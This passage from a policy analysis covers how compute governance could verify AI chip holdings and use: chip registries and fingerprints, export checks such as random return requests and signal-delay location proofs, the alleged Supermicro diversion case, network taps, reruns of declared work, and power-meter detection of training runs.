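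Other experiments suggest that chips have stable differences. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40s by how long each processing unit takes to reach the chip's shared cache memory. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the units differed enough to tell the two chips apart every time. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a similar pattern stayed almost unchanged while the chips worked at full load. That experiment used one chip from each of two models, so it doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model.

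*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes small rounding differences that distinguish one type of processor from another but not two processors of the same type. An inspector could use them to detect that an operator had replaced an H100 with a cheaper model.

A chip's fingerprint doesn't rely on a stored secret that a thief could extract, and a flaw in a cryptographic algorithm doesn't make the fingerprint easier to imitate. But an operator who obtained the register could look up the right answer, and one who could simulate the chip fast enough wouldn't need the register. Rival states might therefore each record fingerprints at the factory using their own secret seeds, so that none has to trust another's register.

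### From the factory to the datacenter

Shavit's directory starts at the factory because few companies can make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below. Each plant processes silicon wafers that contain many chips. Other companies may cut up the wafers, package the chips and build them into servers, and these later steps take place in many more locations.

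The record has to begin before the individual chips have identifiers. If a wafer yields 50 working chips, an operator who diverted 258 wafers would have enough chips for a 90-day job of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and none of those chips would be in the catalogue. Shavit proposes secure transport at each step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its identifier to that owner.

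Baker goes through the ways chips could escape such a system and suggests checks for each. Most of these checks adapt methods from nuclear inspections.

| How chips could escape | Suggested checks |
|---|---|
| A known factory reports fewer chips than it makes | Instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, monitoring of shipments |
| A known factory hides extra machines | Searches for machines and secret rooms, suppliers' sales records |
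| A state builds a secret factory | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |
| Someone diverts chips in transit | Video during the journey, random checks at the destination |
| An owner moves chips to a secret site | Random checks of listed chips, cameras at known sites |
| An owner pretends to have destroyed chips | Inspectors or cameras present at the destruction |

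Ordinary sales records often don't show who ends up with a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a project that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, notes that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers and never runs them.

Intermediaries can also hide the real buyer. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted \$2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent most of them on to China. According to the indictment, the company had no capacity to store or use that many. The sale would have looked normal in a custody record, but random audits would have required the company to produce particular servers. If half the servers were already gone, a random sample of seven would have had a 99 percent chance of including a missing one.

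An audited buyer could claim to have shipped the requested chip the day before. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that inspectors always have time to select some. The directory could also require matching reports from the seller and the buyer, and keep the seller responsible until both reports arrive.

The catalogue needs separate entries for each chip's owner, operator and location. A datacenter developer and an AI company may own chips jointly, a cloud company may rent them to someone else, and any of these companies may have its headquarters in another country. The inspector has to know whom to ask for access to the chips and who can explain what they computed.

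### Broken and scrapped chips

Owners must be able to remove dead chips from the list, so they could hide working chips by reporting them as dead. Suppose an operator with a million H100s reports 1 percent of them destroyed in a year. If all 10,000 still work, they can finish a job of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 116 days at full use, and no sample from the updated list will include them.

Inspectors could attend the destruction or watch it through cameras that the operator can't control. Shavit would also have the authorities investigate any owner who loses many chips or damages them beyond recognition. Baker offers a simpler alternative: storing retired chips under supervision until they are obsolete. This works poorly with a legal limit in FLOP, because old chips are slower but enough of them can still reach the same total.

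### Who may read the list, and who keeps it

A complete catalogue would reveal how much computing power each company had and where a government kept its military datacenters. States have accepted comparable disclosures before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to declare the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

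Inspectors can draw a random sample without reading every entry. An operator could hand over only a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry before the draw, and reveal the selected entries afterwards. But the inspector couldn't see whether two operators had listed the same chip, so somebody would still have to compare all the identifiers in confidence.

Choosing who keeps the directory is harder in an international agreement. A chipmaker knows best which chips it has made, but Shavit points out that it could collude with an operator and build in a hidden way to disable a chip's logging. A rival state would have similar doubts about a list kept by another government alone. Shavit therefore proposes that an international consortium monitor the factories and maintain the directory for all the parties.

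Publishing the design of a chip's security hardware would let each state look for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open design of this kind, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to use another, called Caliptra. States would then have to confirm that the factory built the published design, which is another reason to let inspectors observe production.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international rules on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without such inspections, the registry depends on manufacturers to report everything they make.

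### What checking the list would cost

Shavit and Baker propose similar systems. Shavit uses one random sample both to confirm who owns a chip and to read its log. Baker adds cameras, factory monitoring and searches for unlisted chips, so that a single failed check is not enough to hide a stockpile. By Baker's count, anyone who tried to gather and use many chips in secret would have to get past at least five layers of defence.

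If each layer had a 50 percent chance of detecting the attempt and failed independently of the others, all five would fail about 3 percent of the time. A government that controls the factory, the roads and the datacenter could defeat several layers at once, so the chance of failure could be much higher. The layers are therefore most convincing when different parties run them.

Baker also made a rough estimate of the cost of inspections. Suppose a violation requires 10,000 chips for a year, out of a worldwide total of $N$. For 90 percent detection, inspectors have to check about

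$$n \approx \frac{2.3}{10{,}000/N} = 0.00023\,N$$

chips a year, or 0.023 percent of them. Baker assumes that each check takes 100 chips out of service for a day. The lost chip time is then

$$0.023\% \times \frac{100}{365} \approx 0.006\%$$

of the total, however many chips there are. Even if AI chips produced the whole of the world's economic output, the inspections would cost only 0.006 percent of it. Baker's corresponding estimate for nuclear inspections is 0.002 percent.

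The assumption of 100 idle chips per check is cautious. If a check takes only one server of eight chips out of service, the loss falls to about 0.0005 percent. But the estimate leaves out the cost of secure transport and changing the chips. It also depends on monitors being able to count a factory's output without stopping production. If they can't, Baker expects the cost to be much higher.

The number of checks would also be manageable. Baker estimates 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, assuming an extreme stock of 2.5 billion chips and violations that need 10,000 to 100,000 of them. By a similarly rough estimate, nuclear inspectors examine around 140,000 items a year, and they also verify 25,000 seals.

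### How complete a list could be in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since they match Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity.

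Epoch AI's estimates of chip holdings are a good start for a list of owners to contact, but an inspector could not yet use them to select individual chips at random. The estimates come from company accounts, analysts' reports and news articles, and do not include identifiers for individual chips. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 percent of the total to particular facilities.

Small errors in such estimates can hide a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to remove a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total. A million H100s could run 77 jobs of $10^{26}$ FLOP at once over 90 days.

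Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest hidden cluster is likely to be much smaller, because the untraced chips are probably spread over many owners, and chips in different places are hard to use for one large training run.

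#### Chips sold before a registry exists

A registry that began with new chips would cover a growing share of the world's computing capacity. If that capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, chips sold before the registry began would make up 38 percent of it after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

This helps with jobs near the frontier, which grow along with the world's capacity. It helps much less with a fixed limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, because 12,900 old H100s can still finish a job of that size in 90 days, whatever their share of the total. The gap closes only when owners register the old chips or the chips wear out.

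Under most proposals, states would have to declare their existing chips when they joined. Manufacturers could supply the serial numbers of every chip they had sold. The directory would then include chips whose owners were unknown, and the number of unclaimed entries would show how many chips were unaccounted for. Inspectors could record a fingerprint of an old chip on their first visit. The fingerprint would identify the chip from then on but reveal nothing about its past.

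Owners of smuggled chips have the strongest reason to stay out of the directory, because registering a chip would mean admitting to having it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An agreement with China might therefore need an amnesty, which would require the United States to accept China keeping chips that US export rules were meant to block.

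#### Chips from outside the United States

A list based on the sales of American companies would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies legally owned just over 5 percent of that capacity at the end of 2025. But by then Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. The list would therefore miss many of the chips that matter most for checking China's compliance.

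Chinese companies also use chips that they don't own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That total includes domestic chips, legal and smuggled imports, and foreign chips that Chinese customers rent over the internet. The rented chips might already be in the catalogue under a foreign cloud company's name, and the inspector would have to ask that company who had used them.

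To list Huawei's chips reliably, inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories that make them, and Chinese inspectors would want the same access to the factories that supply NVIDIA. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible to build today, because such a plant is too large and complex. If that is right, both sides already know which factories to watch, and the main obstacle is agreeing to let each other in.

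## US export checks: fake serial numbers, return requests and location signals

The United States already checks exported chips against a list to catch smugglers. Exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to China. Smugglers avoid this requirement by ordering chips for a company in another country, then shipping them on to China, so the Bureau of Industry and Security must check whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods tested in these checks could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

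### Replica servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say the company bought \$2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least \$510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

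The press release doesn't give the number of chips. If we assume an eight-chip server cost \$400,000, \$510 million would buy about 10,200 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days, which is close to California's threshold for a frontier model.

Prosecutors allege that the group filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to fool anyone who came to check. Supermicro's compliance team audited one warehouse in August 2025. According to KEYT, a Californian television station, the indictment describes an auditor who was off-site being entertained at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas.

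The Department of Commerce inspected the servers in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them at work. According to the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald write, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Supermicro is not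 a defendant, and its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the alleged conduct broke company rules.

A larger sample would not have helped an inspector who only read stickers, because a replica with the right sticker passes every time. The inspector has to switch on the server and use each chip's secret key to verify its identity. A replica fails this test, so a small sample is enough. If a fifth of the servers are replicas, testing 21 randomly chosen servers gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

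Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and the cryptographic test as confirmation. They also suggest that inspectors look for tampered labels and check the people they meet against a list of names the company submitted in advance. The cryptographic test needs power, which servers boxed in a warehouse don't have, so inspectors would have to bring a power supply strong enough to run a server, or pick boxes at random and escort them to a place with suitable power.

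### Calling chips back at random

Another option is to bring the chip to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests would work like this:

1. The Bureau sets up a central registry of chips and their owners. Ideally it also covers chips that one foreign company resells to another.
2. The Bureau, or an auditor it has accredited, draws serial numbers at random.
3. The owners of those chips have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established courier such as FedEx or DHL.
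4. Staff there compare each chip's identifiers with the export records and look for replicas and swapped serial numbers.
5. The Bureau sends the chip back. It could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

The courier makes it harder to send the chip from a forbidden location, and the short deadline makes it harder to bring a smuggled chip back first. A smuggler could still do this, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours. If a smuggler can retrieve half of the requested chips in time, the Bureau has to send about twice as many requests to have the same chance of detection.

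Suppose the Bureau sends 100 requests to a buyer with 20,000 chips. If the buyer has diverted 3 percent of them, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one request is for a diverted chip. If the buyer has diverted 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent.

The Bureau would learn little from finding one diverted chip, because it already knows that smuggling happens. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of all the AI computing capacity sold by then. According to a senator's office cited in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, there are reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than \$100 million each.

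The Bureau needs to know which buyers are diverting chips, so it has to sample each buyer separately. Sending seven requests to each of 500 buyers would take 3,500 requests. A buyer that has diverted half of its chips would then have a 99 percent chance of being asked for a diverted chip, but one that has diverted 1 percent would have a 93 percent chance of not being asked for any. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The Bureau would still need to send some requests elsewhere, because smugglers could otherwise move their business to countries where nobody checks.

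#### Cost and excuses

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to be a small burden, because datacenters already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. This comparison works for large owners, but the burden is heavier for smaller ones. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so 44 return requests would add about a tenth. An owner of 2,000 chips would replace only nine, so 44 requests would be almost five times as many.

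The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. To test a chip's cryptographic key as well as read its label, they would also need a compatible server to plug the chip into.

Some honest owners will miss the deadline because a parcel is held up in customs or a chip has broken. If this happens with 2 percent of requests, an honest owner who receives 100 requests has an 87 percent chance of failing at least one. The Bureau would therefore accuse most such owners if it treated every failure as proof of smuggling, but accepting every excuse would let smugglers escape detection by making the same excuses.

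Avellar and Grunewald would follow up each failure with further investigation or a visit. If the Bureau lacks the staff for this, it could count failures and investigate only owners with more than five failures in 100. It would then investigate about 1.5 percent of honest owners and about 98 percent of owners who had diverted a tenth of their chips and couldn't retrieve them. These figures assume that honest failures are independent, so the Bureau would have to allow for events such as a customs strike that delays every parcel at once.

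### Visits and video

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check where chips are.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
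| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

On-site inspection deserves its high rating only if the inspector tests the equipment. The alleged preparations for the December 2025 on-site inspection would have fooled an inspector who checked only labels. Visits also take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports.

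Video is cheaper but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a datacenter that doesn't exist. In a walkthrough, the auditor can make faking harder by choosing racks during the call and asking staff to hold up a code. Fixed cameras can carry their own cryptographic keys and film each other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. These precautions help show that the video is real and live, but a replica server looks much like a working one on video, so the auditor still needs a signed answer from the chip.

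### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can sign a message can also help prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. A signal in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and has to go there and back, so a reply after $t$ milliseconds means that the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

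kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it would take 17.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the signal may have taken a detour. Each millisecond of unexplained delay, including the time the chip takes to sign the number, adds as much as 100 km of uncertainty. The method can therefore distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not one building from the next. It is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, a distance that adds just 1.5 milliseconds to the round trip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries, which reduces the uncertainty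 by shortening the routes.

They also warn that an operator could use fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works if the limit on reply time is generous. Suppose the inspector accepts replies from Singapore within 30 milliseconds because ordinary internet routes are slow. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct private line could reply in about 26 milliseconds and pass. A limit of 15 milliseconds would prevent this, but some correctly declared chips with poor connections would then fail. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or extract a chip's secret key and have a decoy reply from the permitted location.

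Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of under \$1 million to develop the firmware and \$2.5 million to \$12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. For that price, the Bureau might be able to check every chip with power and a network connection, instead of a sample. It would learn nothing about chips in transit, in storage or in a datacenter cut off from outside networks.

Random sampling could cover chips whose location signals fail to confirm where they are. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and has diverted 1,000 of them. If location signals confirm that 96,000 chips are in the right place, the diverted ones must be among the 4,000 that responded too slowly or not at all, and they make up a quarter of that group. The Bureau would then need only 16 return requests for a 99 percent chance of including a diverted chip, compared with about 459 if it sampled from all the company's chips.

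#### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which uses signal delay. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small fraction of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

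According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software is an open-source program on each server that collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also prove their identity cryptographically. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, works with the software but lacks this feature, so its reports would be easier to fake.

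Nvidia has not given the neoclouds a deadline or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It also plans to visit customers after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for those who fail to comply.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as posted by Rep. Huizenga's office, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

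The revised bill allows up to a year and lets the department choose among methods including inspections, company statements and location signals. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

The bill was not yet law on December 5, 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defence package. Congress still has to pass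 that package, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

#### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

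Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is better evidence than Foster's recollection, because Nvidia can hardly argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring its customers to install tracking software. The number of chips covered doesn't show whether the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

#### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman, makes the commercial case against the bill. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The article warns that the same could happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

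The article attacks three bills together, but the other two restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment much more directly. The Chip Security Act mainly adds a condition to sales that remain legal. But the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the government to refuse more export licences under the act. The office estimates that the Bureau would need ten more employees, at a cost of \$12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate excludes chipmakers' spending on tracking, because the office treats tracking as a condition of getting a licence.

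#### Is tracking itself a security risk?

Foreign buyers may also worry about software that reports to an American company from inside their datacenters. A hacker who broke into the central service could learn where thousands of valuable chips are, and a flaw in the software might give access to the servers. Fleet Intelligence partly addresses this, since its program on the server can only read data and customers can inspect the source code. The basic delay check needs even less information, because the chip only has to sign a random number. However, neither helps a buyer who wants to keep a datacenter's location secret from the American government.

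#### Periodic or random?

The bill may also be too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows the date of an audit has time to borrow chips or set up replicas.

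The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could fix this when it writes the detailed rules. But the department could also satisfy the bill with scheduled visits in which inspectors read serial numbers.

### Chips in permitted places

A chip that passes all these checks may still have been used for a forbidden job. If a Chinese company rents accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, the chips send location signals from Malaysia, have the right serial numbers and arrive at the embassy on time. The Commerce Department therefore introduced separate rules on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Eastland describes them as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off clusters that could train advanced models.

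To enforce such rules, the Bureau needs to know who is using the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business, but they rate the effectiveness of this check as low. They give a medium rating to audits of how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to each customer. Such an audit could reveal that one customer had rented 13,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for a job of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The rental records would look the same whether the customer had trained a new model or run an existing one for millions of users.

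## Evidence without chip logs: network taps, power meters and reruns

To tell whether a customer trained a new model or ran an existing one, an inspector needs evidence of what the chips computed. Shavit's proposal relies on logs that the chips keep themselves. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could protect such logs from a determined government, so they also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the chips. They sort the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own:

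1. Security features built into the chips
2. Network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers
3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. With a team of 20, the chance would be only 18 percent, and people picked for their loyalty would be even less likely to talk.

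### Why a chip's own log may be unreliable

A chip with secure boot runs only signed system software, as Shavit's proposal requires. That software can sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model, a process called attestation. This would give an inspector a more direct view of the computation than any outside sensor could.

The certificate is only as reliable as the chip's security, which has a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and they have a commercial reason to favour speed over security. Shavit also warned that the manufacturer may be colluding with the operator. If a flaw can be fixed only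 with new hardware, replacing four million H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion.

Baker and colleagues therefore still want inspectors to examine random chips for tampering, unless the chips are tamper-proof. If an operator has physically altered the 1 percent of chips that ran a hidden job, a random sample of 459 chips has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

A software attack may leave no physical damage, in which case inspecting every chip would reveal nothing. Inspectors can find a backdoor added at the factory, but they have to take a chip apart and scan as many as 100 layers. They need to examine only one chip if the factory put the same backdoor in all of them.

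### What the inspector samples instead

The datacenter formula, with its correction for imperfect traces, also works for evidence from outside the chips. The chance of a miss is still about $(1-qr)^n$, but $n$ no longer counts chips.

| Evidence | Unit sampled | Participating share $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip log | Chip | Fraction of chips that took part in the job |
| Network tap | Message | Fraction of messages that belong to the job |
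| Rerun | Segment of declared work | Fraction of segments that the operator declared falsely |
| Power meter | Time window | Fraction of windows in which the job was running |

A single meter for a whole datacenter changes the problem most. If a hidden training run never stops, $q$ is 1 and every window contains it. Detection then depends on the trace rate $r$, the chance that the inspector recognises training in a window, rather than on which windows are drawn.

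### Recording a sample of the traffic

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A tap on a connection between servers could record only some of it, because such a connection carries on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If the tap keeps one random message in 100,000, the drive takes more than 11 days to fill.

Even this tiny sample will almost certainly include messages from a large job. If each message is one megabyte, a busy connection carries a million of them in ten seconds. The tap records ten on average, and the chance that it records none is

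$$(1-0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.005\%$$

Working out which program sent the messages is much harder, and Baker and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem. If nobody can distinguish a forbidden job's messages from permitted ones, $r$ is zero and a larger sample doesn't help. The messages may also be encrypted, in which case the operator would have to share the keys with devices that both sides trust. A tap between servers can't record what chips exchange inside a server. The links inside a server are about ten times faster than the links between servers and are often proprietary, so tapping them would require redesigned hardware.

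The operator may worry that the taps are spying devices, so both sides could agree on one simple, published design. The operator would take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions, and the inspector would examine a random sample of installed ones for tampering.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting traffic instead of recording it. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send text to users, but not to exchange the updates of a large training run. Inspectors could then check the connections without interpreting any messages.

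### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

An inspector can also rerun part of the operator's declared work. For training, the inspector repeats the steps between two saved checkpoints, as in Shavit's proposal. For inference, the inspector draws past prompts at random and checks that the declared model gives the recorded answers. A physics simulation can have checkpoints too.

The inspector should pick each segment with a probability proportional to the chip time it used. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 jobs and only one declaration is false, for a job that used 10 percent of the chip time. An inspector who draws 44 jobs at random has a 0.4 percent chance of picking that job, compared with 99 percent for one who draws 44 chip-hours at random and reruns the work declared for each.

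Reruns can't reveal a job that the operator didn't declare. Baker and colleagues propose finding such jobs through compute accounting, in which the inspector adds up the time that the declared work needed and compares it with the time that the chips were running. This is difficult because the inspector doesn't know how efficiently the operator used the chips.

An operator that runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days has 9 million chip-days available. If it declares jobs that total $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, they need 8.7 million chip-days at 40 percent of peak speed, which is nearly all the time available, but only 6.9 million at 50 percent. The other 2.1 million would be enough for a hidden job of $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An inspector who assumes 50 percent won't miss this job, but will also suspect an honest operator whose code reaches only 40 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators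 reach the assumed efficiency.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies too widely for a power meter alone to establish how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers. For 16-bit numbers alone, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

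An inspector who doesn't want to accuse honest operators has to allow for the highest plausible cost. This leaves room for hidden work if the declared work was actually cheap:

$$\text{hidden operations} \leq \frac{(e_{\max}-e_{\min})\,C+\Delta E}{e_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of declared operations, $e_{\max}$ and $e_{\min}$ are the most and least energy each could have used, and $e_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else.

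In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The energy used by each declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, and a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the uncertainty for each declared operation could conceal up to 2.1 hidden ones. Those hidden operations would equal 90 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about other energy use adds 26 percent, for a total of 116 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

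This is an upper limit that an operator may be unable to reach. In a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without exceeding the energy that an honest run could have used, so a power meter alone rules out very little.

Rerunning the declared work lowers the limit from 116 to 34 percent, because the inspector can measure how much energy that work needs. But this works only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. The limit falls to 5.9 percent under several further restrictions, including that the hidden work must resemble two measured configurations of a language model.

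If 5.9 percent also applied to a datacenter of 100,000 H100s, it would still allow a job of $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the European threshold. But the measurements come from A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues don't give a limit for many chips behind one meter.

### Recognising training in a datacenter's power use

A power meter can be more useful for recognising the kind of work than for measuring its amount. Chips in a training run calculate together, then exchange their results, and draw less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole datacenter's power use rises and falls with it. Inference has no shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

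In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could tell from five minutes of power readings if a simulated datacenter's main workload was training. The main workload, either training or inference, had 90 percent of the peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest.

The rhythm is hard to follow because a slow chip or a congested cable can change its speed. The detector therefore splits the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from frame to frame. Its score is

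$$V = \frac{1}{36}\max\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{36}\lvert k_j-k_{j-1}\rvert\right]$$

where $k_j$ is the frequency chosen in frame $j$, numbered from lowest to highest, and $L_{k_j,j}$ is the logarithm of its strength relative to that frame's median. The second sum penalises jumps. The maximum is over all possible sequences of frequencies.

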